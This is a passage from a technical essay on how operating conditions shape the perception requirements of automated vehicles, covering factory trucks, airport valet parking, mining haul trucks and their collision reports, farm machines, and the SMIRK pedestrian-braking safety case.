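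Within the site, the truck's maximum speed depends on its clearance from fixed structures, the class of zone and whether the detection of persons is active. These conditions come from a table in the 2020 edition, part of which the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) reproduces. The table also shows where the floor needs markings or extra warnings and where the truck may restart by itself. Clearance matters because even a slow truck weighing several tonnes can crush someone who has no room to step aside.

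Each measure on the ground removes something from the specification of the scanner:

| What the site operator supplies | What the scanner doesn't have to handle |
|---|---|
| Trained adults | People who walk towards the truck or ignore it |
| An enclosed area | Children, dogs, prams and cyclists passing through |
| A level, smooth floor | Ramps and kerbs that cross the scan plane |
| Free space beside the truck's route | Walls and racks inside the protective field |
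| Rules for parked forklifts and wide loads | Objects above the scan plane |
| Markings on glass doors and a ban on leaving them half open | Transparent obstacles |

The first and fourth rows closely follow SICK's and ISO's instructions, and the others are plausible measures that depend on the site. Many of the measures rely on people following instructions. Under the standard, manufacturers can't assume perfect discipline, because it also covers misuse they could reasonably foresee. For example, it is fairly predictable that a trained worker will take a short cut across the truck's route. The scanner can detect this worker, but the calculated stopping distance relies on the worker standing still at the last moment.

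### From the hall to the yard

Many site operators also want trucks to carry goods between buildings. The trucks can drive just as slowly outdoors and stay inside the same fence, but rain can fall through their protective field.

For a long time, manufacturers had no easy way to show that a safety scanner worked in bad weather. PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications* quotes a TÜV Rheinland expert on the need for reliable operation in fog, rain and snow. It reports that SICK's outdoor scanner was certified on the basis of a new specification, IEC TS 62998.

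SICK specifies the scanner for rain of up to 10 mm an hour, snowfall equivalent to up to 3 mm of water an hour, and fog with a visual range of at least 50 m. Within these limits, the scanner can generally be available 99 per cent of the time with the full 4 m field if it waits for four rotations instead of two. SICK derived the 99 per cent figure from a simulation based on real measurements. In a ten-hour shift, the scanner would cause about six minutes of needless stops, which most operators could probably accept. Outside the limits, SICK no longer guarantees detection, so the site needs a way to detect an ODD exit, such as rain becoming too heavy. The scanner does measure the dirt on its own front cover, and switches off its safety outputs if there is too much.

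Bad weather also reduces the permitted speed. In heavy fog, SICK recommends a protective field no longer than 2 m. With this field, the illustrative truck may drive at 4.8 km/h on dry ground, or 3.6 km/h if wet ground halves its deceleration. SICK sells a function that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the weather in this way. Waiting for four rotations instead of two also lengthens the stopping distance, by 16 cm at 7.2 km/h if one rotation takes 40 milliseconds.

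Uneven ground is harder to deal with, because the scan plane is horizontal only if the truck is. ISO 3691-4 defines the floor as level and smooth, with concrete and asphalt as examples. If a truck with a 3.4 m field and a scan plane 200 mm above the ground approaches a ramp that rises by 10 per cent, the plane meets the ramp's surface 2 m beyond its foot, so the truck stops unnecessarily 1.4 m before the ramp. The scanner can also miss a person, which is more dangerous. If a bump tilts the truck upwards by two degrees, the plane is about 300 mm above the ground 3 m ahead and passes over a person lying there.

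An empty, open yard can also stop the truck. If the scanner detects nothing within its measuring range for a long time, its tamper protection switches off the safety outputs, because somebody might have interfered with the scanner. SICK lets users turn this protection off for large areas, but they must then check regularly that nothing is blocking the front cover.

Mixed traffic weakens both restrictions. A lorry at 15 km/h covers almost 10 m in the 2.3 s that the truck takes to stop, so a 4 m protective field cannot prevent a collision between them. Either the lorry driver has to give way or the operator has to separate the routes. The truck may also miss the trailer of a parked lorry, because the scan plane can pass between the wheels and under the loading bed. Lorry drivers may come from other companies and have had no training. The protective field was not designed for untrained people,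 but the operator can brief drivers at the gate or require them to stay in their cabs.

### Automated parking at Stuttgart airport

In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at a garage entrance and the car drives to a space by itself. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz presented a pilot system in the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart in 2017, according to Bosch's *Driverless parking from Hamburg to Munich*. Two years later, the Stuttgart regional authority allowed it to operate there without a human supervisor, as Mercedes-Benz's *World first* (2019) reported.

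On 30 November 2022, Mercedes-Benz (2022) announced that the Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved the system for commercial use in P6, a garage at Stuttgart airport run by the company APCOA. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch both describe this as the world's first approval for commercial use of a level 4 parking function, which drives without human supervision within its ODD. Bosch's *World first* adds that the service was at first limited to certain variants of two models, the S-Class and the EQS. The initial ODD therefore covered only one building and a few variants of car.

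Autocar's *Bosch and Mercedes-Benz introduce driverless valet parking* describes how the driver books a space through an app and leaves the car in a drop-off zone. The system then checks whether the route to the space is clear, and the driver receives a message when the car is on its way.

Factory trucks carry their own scanners, but the automated parking system at Stuttgart Airport detects lanes and obstacles with cameras installed in the garage, as Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking* explains. A member of Bosch's management board, quoted in The Engineer's *Automated valet parking approved at Stuttgart Airport*, said the company chose to make the garage intelligent from the outset.

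The international standard for automated parking systems, ISO 23374-1, covers level 4 driving of unoccupied vehicles in a defined area of a parking facility. It allows the car to perform most of the driving functions, equipment in the building to perform most of them, or the two to share them.

Putting the cameras in the building makes part of the specification easier. The cameras don't move, so their background hardly changes, and developers can record the same pillars, lamps and floor markings that the system will encounter. They can also walk through the garage and check, metre by metre, which part of the floor each camera covers. But the radio link between the building and the car becomes part of the safety function. The car has to stop by itself if the link fails. Even when the link works, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 17 cm to the stopping distance at 6 km/h.

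### What returns when anyone may walk in

If the parking car drives at 6 km/h, with the 0.5 s delay and 4 m/s² deceleration used earlier for a car, it stops within 1.2 m in about 0.9 s. Detecting something straight ahead is therefore no harder than for a factory truck, and a needless stop is similarly disruptive. The car still doesn't need to distinguish a suitcase from a dog in its lane.

The difficulty is that a child can run into the car's path from the side. At 2 m/s, the child covers 1.8 m while the car is stopping, so the perception function has to monitor a strip at least 1.8 m wide on each side of the path, plus a margin for measurement errors. For the factory truck, about 0.6 m on each side was enough because nobody was supposed to run into its path.

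In a garage, this strip is full of parked cars, so a rule that stops the automated car for anything in the strip would keep it from moving at all. The function has to distinguish things that may enter the lane in the next second from those that will stay where they are, a judgement the factory truck did not have to make. Fixed cameras help because the system can compare their current image with one from a minute ago. But a parked car whose driver has just got in looks the same as before until it pulls out.

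The function also has to detect the child before the child reaches the lane. A sensor on the moving car can't see into the gap between two parked cars until the car is almost alongside. A ceiling camera can look down into some of these gaps, but not all. Suppose the camera is 2.5 m above the floor, and the far edge of a van's 2 m high roof is 4 m away horizontally. A child 0.9 m tall standing behind the van is hidden up to 8.8 m beyond that edge. Behind a car 1.5 m high, the hidden stretch is 2.4 m. The garage therefore needs cameras that look into each gap from different sides, and a different arrangement of tall vehicles can create a new blind spot.

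Size also becomes a requirement again, because a toddler's leg may be narrower than the 70 mm cylinder and a toddler lying on the floor may be lower than a scan plane at 200 mm. Smaller test bodies could represent both. But if the cameras feed a trained network, a dummy would not represent every child the way a cylinder represents every leg to a laser scanner. The developers would again need thousands of independent examples, including children crouching, being carried or half hidden by a luggage trolley.

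Other requirements concern people who are not in the lane. If the car is supposed to be empty, a person or a system has to check that no child is still in the back seat. Visitors who drive their own cars may reverse without looking or expect a wave before they move. Training covers much of this behaviour in a factory, but a garage operator can't count on visitors to read signs.

The approval for P6 shows that a German authority accepted a solution to these problems for one garage. It doesn't provide a miss rate for children, and it wouldn't automatically apply to a garage with lower ceilings, narrower lanes or fewer cameras.

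### Field length, field width and the open gate

The two cases suggest that the length of the area the function must watch depends mainly on the vehicle's speed. Its width depends on how fast people may enter the vehicle's path, multiplied by the time the vehicle needs to stop. Limiting the vehicle's speed reduces both. Access control and training mainly reduce the width and the part of the length that allows for people walking towards the vehicle.

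If the illustrative factory truck drove at 30 km/h behind the same fence, with only trained adults on the site, its protective field would have to be 41 m long. Beams half a degree apart would be 36 cm apart at the far end, so the scanner could miss a leg. A straight strip of 41 m would also nearly always contain a rack, a wall or another truck. Raising the speed alone would therefore require sensors with a much longer range and software that can determine whether an object is really in the way.

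If the operator instead kept the truck at 7.2 km/h and opened the gate to the public, the field length calculated for a person standing still would remain 3.4 m. But a child running at 2 m/s can cover 4.6 m in the 2.3 s that the truck takes to stop. The field would need that much extra width on each side, which most aisles don't have. Stronger brakes would reduce the extra width, but the truck could drop its load.

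Stopping for anything works as a rule only while the field is small enough to be empty most of the time, which requires both low speed and a fence. Low speed makes the field short, as in the garage, which a fence alone does not do, but without a fence the field is still too wide for the rule.

This also limits what developers can learn from restricted sites. Heyn and colleagues describe the hope that experience from many small contexts will carry over to wider ones, such as motorways, but they doubt that current methods can cope with the growth in possible situations. The calculation of stopping distance carries over, but the assumption that a person will recognise the danger and stand still does not, because it depends on the people at the site rather than on the truck.

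The two restrictions also differ in whether the truck can detect a violation. ISO 3691-4 includes requirements for detecting overspeed, so the truck can stop when it exceeds its speed limit. Its scanner cannot detect that a gate has been left open, and it measures the same distances from a visitor's leg as from a trained worker's. If a visitor walks in, the truck therefore continues at its usual speed, with a protective field that is too small for someone who doesn't know to stand still.

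## Haul trucks in mines: controlled traffic at higher speed

Open-pit mines control who may enter, as factories do, but their driverless trucks are much faster and heavier than factory vehicles. A Komatsu 930E carries 290 tonnes of rock, weighs about 500 tonnes loaded and can exceed 60 km/h. Komatsu introduced the first commercial system for driverless haulage in 2008. In April 2026, Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* reported that the company had put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest size class into service.

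China and Australia have the largest fleets. The research firm GlobalData, whose figures Mining Technology published, counted 2,090 autonomous trucks in China in July 2025, up from 562 a year earlier, compared with 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile. A year later, EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) put that supplier's own total at more than 2,500. The six trucks in the announcement first drove without safety drivers only on the day shift, with night shifts to follow.

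The following stopping distances are for an illustrative truck with a delay of 1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s² on a dry, level road. A wet road might halve that deceleration. A dry 10 per cent downhill ramp halves it too, because gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the braking.

| Speed | Dry and level | Wet and level, or dry and downhill |
|---|---|---|
| 14 km/h | 8 m | 11 m |
| 27 km/h | 22 m | 36 m |
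| 40 km/h | 42 m | 73 m |
| 60 km/h | 86 m | 156 m |

A factory truck can stop for anything within 4 m because that space is usually empty. On a busy haul road, another vehicle is often within the next 42 m, so a mine has to organise its traffic as well as detect obstacles.

### Positions sent by radio

In a typical system, surveyors map the roads, intersections and dumps, and a central computer assigns each truck a route on that map. The truck finds its own position by satellite navigation and motion sensors. Every authorised vehicle with a driver reports its position by radio. The truck's radar or lidar has to detect anything that is neither on the map nor reporting its position.

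The safety standard for these systems is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining*. Its second edition was published in 2019, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. The first edition (2017) defines an autonomous operating zone, in which machines may drive themselves, and an access control system, which can be a physical or electronic barrier. People and manned machines can work in the zone alongside autonomous ones if the system monitors them (Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen, 2020, *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*).

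A position message is much easier to specify than the recognition of a vehicle in an image. It contains an identity, a position, a direction, a speed and a time. Engineers can set a maximum position error of, say, a metre and require trucks to stop if a message is more than a second late. They can test both limits without considering the vehicle's colour or the lighting.

Radio can also report a vehicle behind a bend or rock wall that no sensor on the truck could detect. Two trucks approaching each other, each at 40 km/h, need 84 m between them to stop before they meet, plus 22 m if their last known positions are a second old. The central computer can avoid the encounter by holding one truck back.

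Broadcasting also reduces how often safety depends on the perception function. Suppose 30 manned vehicles each spend 3,000 hours a year in the zone and cross a truck's path twice an hour. That makes 180,000 crossings a year, and a perception function that misses one vehicle in a thousand would miss a vehicle at 180 of them. Now suppose each vehicle has a transmitter that fails unnoticed once in 10,000 hours, for an hour at a time. Only 18 crossings a year then depend on perception, and the same function would miss a vehicle about once in 55 years.

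This calculation assumes that every vehicle in the zone has a transmitter. The computer can detect when a registered vehicle stops transmitting, but it has no record of a vehicle that never registered. Trained staff also sometimes enter without permission. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who drove into a controlled area without following the entry process because they assumed it was safe once an empty truck had passed. A loaded haul truck travelling at about 20 km/h collided with them as they left. People can make this mistake whether or not the truck has a driver.

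### What the truck still has to detect

The map replaces the detection of lanes, signs and traffic lights, and positions sent by radio replace most of the detection of other vehicles. Access control should keep out children and cyclists. The perception system still has to detect people on foot, fallen rocks and vehicles without a working transmitter.

The perception clause in the 2017 edition of ISO 17757 takes up only about a page and covers four kinds of failure: missing an object or detecting it late, reporting one that doesn't exist, misjudging an object's location, and misclassifying an object. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, treats perception as one of several layers of protection. It recommends separating autonomous trucks from manned vehicles where possible and suggests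 separate roads for light vehicles.

Fallen rock, for example, remains difficult to detect. At 42 m, a rock 30 cm high spans about 0.4 degrees vertically, so a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart may hit it only once. At 73 m, the wet stopping distance from 40 km/h, the rock can fit between two beams. A rut or a ridge of spilled ore may look much the same as a rock, and comparing the lidar data with the map helps only if the survey is recent.

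The truck's tyres are more than 3.5 m high and can roll over some small rocks. But if engineers tell the truck to ignore anything below a certain height, it may also ignore a person lying on the road. They therefore have to choose between a truck that stops for every low obstacle, a perception function that can tell a person from a rock, and a rule that nobody may be on foot on the road. A mine can enforce that rule much better than a city can, but a driver may still get out after a breakdown.

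Dust reflects laser light, so a lidar may register a dust cloud as an obstacle. If the software filters out these reflections, it may also discard those from a vehicle inside the cloud. Radar penetrates dust better but has lower resolution.

Tiusanen and colleagues report that sensors deteriorate gradually as conditions get worse, often without a clear limit. They also found no standard definition of outdoor conditions. For example, a requirement might call for operation in fog without stating the fog's density, droplet size or lighting. Manufacturers can set such limits themselves. SICK did so for its outdoor scanner, but that scanner's protective field is only a tenth as long as this truck needs at 40 km/h. Tiusanen and colleagues found that the standards they reviewed restricted safety concepts based on the machine's own sensors to indoor use. For busy outdoor sites, the usual concept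 was isolation and access control.

Mining companies have also tried to describe the remaining situations one by one. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) summarises collision-avoidance requirements from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group. The group's storyboards cover situations such as tailgating, a blind approach or a pedestrian entering the area, and give the expected response and the conditions that may affect it. The values depend on the site, so a storyboard does not give a single detection distance for every mine.

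### An intersection that existed only in the control system

In 2014, a driverless truck hit a manned water cart, which sprays haul roads to keep down dust, during a night shift at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* names the mine, and WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives the regulator's account. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to line up with an excavator. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers about its use. The water cart's driver, coming the other way, noticed the truck's path too late and suffered minor injuries.

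The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't respond in time. Earlier detection might not have been enough, because the danger came from the truck's own route. Until the truck began to turn, the cart was presumably an ordinary oncoming vehicle, and if trucks braked for every oncoming vehicle within 84 m, they could hardly pass each other on a two-way road.

The main failure was therefore procedural. WorkSafe Western Australia found that the mine had inadequate processes for planning and assigning roads in the control system. These processes rested on the assumption that drivers would know about an intersection because it was in the system. The cart had a display showing the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of that path at the time. Position data alone could not have solved this, because it shows where a vehicle is, not where it will turn. The regulator's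 code of practice, published the following year, lists the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks to consider.

In another case, people's movements led to the collision. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes an accident at Wilpinjong coal mine in May of that year. The manned excavator had moved into the path of the reversing dozer, according to Safe to Work's *Regulator uncovers cause of Wilpinjong autonomous machinery collision*. The excavator's driver was trapped but unhurt. The regulator's chief inspector cited poor sight lines and a breakdown in communications as contributing factors.

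### Rain on the haul road

Two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in March 2019 after heavy rain, with nobody nearby. Mining Technology reported that one was carrying ore at 27 km/h and the other was travelling empty at 14 km/h. BHP said that the rain had made the road slippery and that one truck had slid into the other.

If BHP's explanation is right, the failure lay in assuming that the site's road had enough grip for the assigned speed. Knowing the other truck's exact position does not help if there is too little grip to stop in time. With the illustrative values, a truck travelling at 27 km/h stops within 36 m on a wet, level road. On a wet ramp that descends at 10 per cent, gravity cancels almost all of the 1 m/s² of braking available, and the truck hardly slows down.

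As with snow and speed, separate limits on rain and gradient would miss this combination. A camera can recognise a wet surface, but grip also depends on the clay, the tyres and how recently a water cart has passed. The mine could measure grip with a test vehicle, or the trucks could estimate it from wheel slip and report it to the central computer, which would lower the speed or close the ramp.

The code of practice gives suspending work in adverse weather as an example of a control, but Mining Technology pointed out that the code offers no specific guidance on heavy rain. Each mine therefore has to decide when rain counts as an ODD exit, weighing the production lost by stopping early against the risk that stopping late leaves a truck on a ramp where it can no longer brake.

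### Approaching a stopped truck

A truck that loses its radio connection stops, because it no longer receives the positions of other vehicles. Stopping is sensible and feasible on a mine site, but somebody then has to restart the truck or fetch it. Tiusanen and colleagues note that a road vehicle with a fault should instead remain controllable long enough to leave the traffic.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped as intended after a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to recover them, and both trucks drove forward unexpectedly while the operators were trying to board. In May 2021, WorkSafe Western Australia recommended a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls, and safe states that people in the field can recognise.

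A similar sequence ended in a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. During a radio failure, an excavator operator set down the bucket and left the cab. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (Australia's Mining Monthly) reports that the connection returned while the operator was on the way back and could not move the boom out of the truck's way in time. The chief inspector of coal mines told the publication that no equipment had been defective. The inspectorate advised mines to review their procedures for starting up after communications outages.

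Both cases suggest a failure of procedure, although perception could have provided another barrier. To provide it, the truck would have to check the space beside and in front of it before moving, which is a different task from watching the road ahead. For example, if a sensor is 2 m above the ground and its lowest beam points 10 degrees down, the beam passes over a 1.7 m tall person standing less than 1.7 m away.

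After an operator stops all machines by remote command, ISO 17757 requires an operator to act before the machines move again. Applying this rule after a radio failure would help only if the operator knew where everyone was. The operator may have lost that information in the failure, so someone on the ground has to confirm everyone's location.

### Crops, dust and animals on private land

Farmers also control access to their land, and Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) for farm automation acknowledges the mining code. Farm machines can be slow too, and a harvester travelling at 6 km/h would stop within 2.4 m with the same delay and deceleration as the haul truck. But it can't stop for everything within that distance, because it is supposed to drive into the crop.

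The perception function therefore has to distinguish a person crouching in wheat from the wheat, or a fawn lying still in grass from the grass. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the standard for obstacle protection on farm machines, lists crops as something that hides people and that a machine may wrongly classify as an obstacle. It also lists dust, mud and holes. A thermal sensor can help find a person or an animal, but not if their surroundings are equally warm. ISO states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions.

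The crop also changes within a season, from bare soil to maize taller than a person, and what the machine should do depends on the work. A mower has to drive into tall grass, while a sprayer in the same field may have to keep to its wheel tracks. Felske and colleagues therefore argue that an agricultural ODD must describe the work as well as the driving. They add a seventh layer, for the work process, to a six-layer model of road traffic that covers road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information.

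They then derive scenarios from the seven layers and check them against the ODD, revising both until they are consistent. This can reveal a contradiction, such as a scenario with wet soil in an ODD that permits only dry soil. However, if nobody has thought of a fawn in the grass, it will be missing from both the scenarios and the ODD, and the check won't reveal the omission.

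## Pedestrian emergency braking on an empty country road: a complete published specification

A simulator contains only what programmers have put in it, so developers who work in one can list everything their vehicle may meet. Farmers and mine operators cannot do this. A group of Swedish researchers and companies made such a list for a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, its requirements and its tests. The paper first appeared in April 2022, and a journal published it in 2023.

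SMIRK assists a human driver and can only brake. It runs in a commercial simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They published the program code, 185 GB of labelled images and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its ODD. They built the safety case using AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 pieces of evidence. It covers only the learned component. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the software, assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

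### A road with at most one person on it

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal conditions so that they could finish the safety case:

| | What the ODD permits | What the specification can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Single-lane asphalt with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, between open green fields | Junctions, pavements, parked cars that hide people |
| Traffic | None | Other vehicles, including any behind the car |
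| People | At most one, standing or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Groups, people who turn or stop |
| Car | At most 70 km/h, headlights off | Motorway distances |
| Weather and light | Clear day, sun overhead, clean sensors | Night, low sun, rain, snow, fog |

Nobody could enforce this ODD on a real country road, where anyone may walk. A second pedestrian would put the car outside the ODD, and the car could recognise this only by detecting both people.

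SMIRK's radar measures the distance and speed of objects ahead. If the time to collision falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second network checks whether the figure resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

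At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 m in four seconds, which explains why most of the requirements apply within 80 m. With the delay of 0.5 s and deceleration of 4 m/s² used earlier for a car, it would stop within 57 m, with about 20 m to spare.

The two limits match only if the pedestrian isn't approaching the car, but the ODD also includes pedestrians running towards it at almost 15 km/h. The closing speed is then about 85 km/h, and the time to collision falls below four seconds at 94 m. One requirement is for detection from that moment, but the numerical limits apply only from 80 m, 0.6 s later. The difference matters for small figures, as SMIRK missed the child in 24 per cent of the final test images taken from more than 80 m away.

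### From the safety goal to six limits

According to the safety goal, SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe failure, although the driver can still brake in that case. The driver can do almost nothing about needless full braking, which they call potentially fatal even though the ODD excludes any traffic that could hit the car from behind.

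They set the following limits for the perception function:

| Property | Range | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 m | At least 93 per cent |
| Miss rate | 50 m | At most 7 per cent |
| False detections | 80 m | At most one in 1,000 images |
| Misses in five consecutive images | 80 m | At most one, in 99 per cent of sequences |
| Position error | 80 m | At most 50 cm |
| Processing speed | | At least ten images a second |

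These limits are much more specific than most of the requirements in the Swedish interviews, but some are still ambiguous, such as "accuracy", which can be calculated in several ways. In the tests, Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect function would have scored only 96.3 per cent on their final test set. With twice as many images without a pedestrian, a perfect function would have failed the accuracy requirement.

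They also don't specify the direction of the position error. At 80 m, 50 cm sideways corresponds to about six pixels in SMIRK's camera. Along the road, one pixel corresponds to about 5 m at that distance if the camera is 1.4 m above the ground, so only the radar could meet the 50 cm limit.

The limit on false detections allows more false braking than it seems to, because SMIRK can brake after a single image. Suppose a cardboard box lies in the lane, and the camera takes 40 images of it in the four seconds before the car would reach it. If each image has a one in 1,000 chance of a false detection, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4 per cent, so the specification would allow full braking for about one box in 25. That is acceptable only if boxes are rare, which the ODD ensures.

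### Limits borrowed from a city crossing

Borg and colleagues adapted many requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, September 2020), which derived requirements for a self-driving car in British towns. The car's ODD is daylight in varying weather, and it must stop at a pedestrian crossing if someone is crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that people cross only at pedestrian crossings, and that anyone within a metre of one wants to cross.

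Their function must identify these people from 50 m away. They justify the distance by assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road. The car then stops in about three seconds, and the formula given earlier puts its braking distance at 25 m. It would cover 50 m in that time if it did not slow down. The requirement is therefore stricter than these assumptions justify, which does no harm, but it shows how easily a wrong calculation can remain in a specification. SMIRK's limit on the miss rate also applies within 50 m.

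The five-image rule spans more time and distance in SMIRK than it did before Borg and colleagues adopted it. Gauerhof and colleagues permit at most one miss in five images because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and the software that receives the results ignores changes that last for only one image. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five images span a sixth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h covers 2.8 m. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so five images span half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h covers 9.7 m.

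### How often two misses fall in five images

Borg and colleagues added that the five-image rule must hold in 99 per cent of sequences. A function with a permissible miss rate could meet or fail this requirement, depending on how its misses are distributed.

Let p be the chance of missing the pedestrian in one image, and assume that the misses are independent. The chance of no miss in five images is (1 − p)⁵. The chance of exactly one miss is 5p(1 − p)⁴, because the miss can fall on any of the five images. The share of sequences that meet the rule is the sum:

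(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

For a miss rate of 7 per cent, this gives 0.696 + 0.262 = 0.958, so the rule would hold in about 96 per cent of sequences rather than the required 99 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent, less than half of what the specification permits within 50 m. A function could therefore meet the miss-rate limit comfortably and still fail the 99 per cent requirement.

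Real misses are correlated, because two consecutive images are a tenth of a second apart and show the same person in the same clothes against almost the same background. If the network misses the person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. In the final tests, the detection network on its own missed the pedestrian in 210 of 152,186 images taken within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002 per cent of the sequences would have contained two or more misses. The actual share was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high.

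Most of these misses occurred at the edge of the picture. The network missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians who were just entering or leaving the camera's view. Its misses within 50 m also total 165, so the two sets are almost certainly the same. A person who is half in the picture usually stays that way for several images.

For braking, the average miss rate matters less than the longest run of misses. If misses were independent and occurred in 7 per cent of images, SMIRK would miss five images in a row less than twice in a million sequences, and it needs only one detection to brake. But if misses cluster, the car may travel a long way without detecting a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, it travels another 1.9 m with each miss. With the braking values above, the car can miss the first ten images after the time to collision falls below four seconds and still stop in time. Unlike the five-image rule,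 a limit of ten misses in a row would follow directly from the stopping distance.

### What the data must contain

Borg and colleagues then derived requirements for the images. As in the earlier paper, the images have to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Some of the links are easy to follow:

| Requirement on the perception function | Requirement on the data |
|---|---|
| Detection within 80 m | Distances from 10 to 100 m |
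| Position error of at most 50 cm | A marked box that contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension |
| Detection in any upright pose | All viewing angles, and every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h |
| Detection of any appearance | All types of pedestrian in the ODD |
| Few false detections | Other objects that may appear |

Gauerhof and colleagues explain the requirement on boxes. If an annotator left an outstretched arm outside the box, the network could match the box well and still be more than 50 cm wrong about where the person is. The upper limit on box size prevents annotators from drawing boxes so large that free road counts as a pedestrian.

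The earlier paper calls for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances and weather. Borg and colleagues deliberately replaced "sufficient" with "all" or "complete". They could do this partly because they took the pedestrian types in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue, which contains eight suitable figures: six women and men in casual, business casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. In the specification, "all types of pedestrian" therefore means these eight figures.

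Borg and colleagues put each pedestrian figure through 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the figure crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road. The eight figures give 4,928 scenarios, and another 100 use spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The shares of men, women and children roughly follow fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but they raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias.

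The data requirements include pedestrians who are standing still, but none of the 4,928 scenarios shows one, because the slowest figure moves at 1 m/s. Borg and colleagues mention that some systems have difficulty with stationary pedestrians. SMIRK did brake for the three stationary figures in the later driving tests, so the omission may not matter in this case.

### What the tests found

The network learned from three figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman. The developers tested it on two others. A separate team then used the businesswoman, the boy and the construction worker for the final test, on 208,884 images. The following results are from that test:

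| Limit | Detection network alone | With rejection of unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93 per cent | 96.1 per cent | 94.4 per cent |
| Miss rate of at most 7 per cent | 0.18 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| False detections in at most 0.1 per cent of images | 0.21 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| Two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences | 0.13 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

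The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the software was fast enough. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but they tested the five-image rule against a limit of 3 per cent, not the 1 per cent that follows from their specification. By the written limits, the network alone has too many false detections, and the complete system breaks the five-image rule. In the developers' own test on two other figures, the complete system met all the written limits.

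The final team also drove the simulated car towards pedestrians. Three starting positions, three distances, six figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds give 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values occurs at least once, such as "child" with "far away". This method saves a lot of time, but it can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a child far away from a fast car.

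SMIRK began to brake at the first possible image in all 25 scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. The short distance alone hardly explains why it slowed so little, since in the first collision the car lost almost 8 m/s within 15 m. Neither collision violated the safety goal, which requires SMIRK to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

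Much of the reason for the low miss rates is also that the simulator's background hardly varies, apart from the clouds. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on real street videos and obtained a miss rate of 47 per cent for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall. That figure is an average over stricter and looser settings, so it isn't directly comparable with SMIRK's, but an adult 80 m away is even smaller in SMIRK's camera, at about 19 pixels tall.

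The same videos failed most of the data requirements that Gauerhof and colleagues had written for them. The recordings came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they contained no British crossings. They also lacked fog, people running, people with umbrellas and people with disabilities, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 m. The requirements were useful because they exposed these gaps. SMIRK's developers avoided such gaps by generating images to match the requirements.

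### Rejecting unfamiliar input

The developers added the second network because the detection network sometimes mistook a cone or a pyramid for a pedestrian. The second network compresses the part of the image around the detected figure to about 3 per cent of its size and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this with the training images, so it usually reconstructs similar figures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds a threshold, SMIRK ignores the detection.

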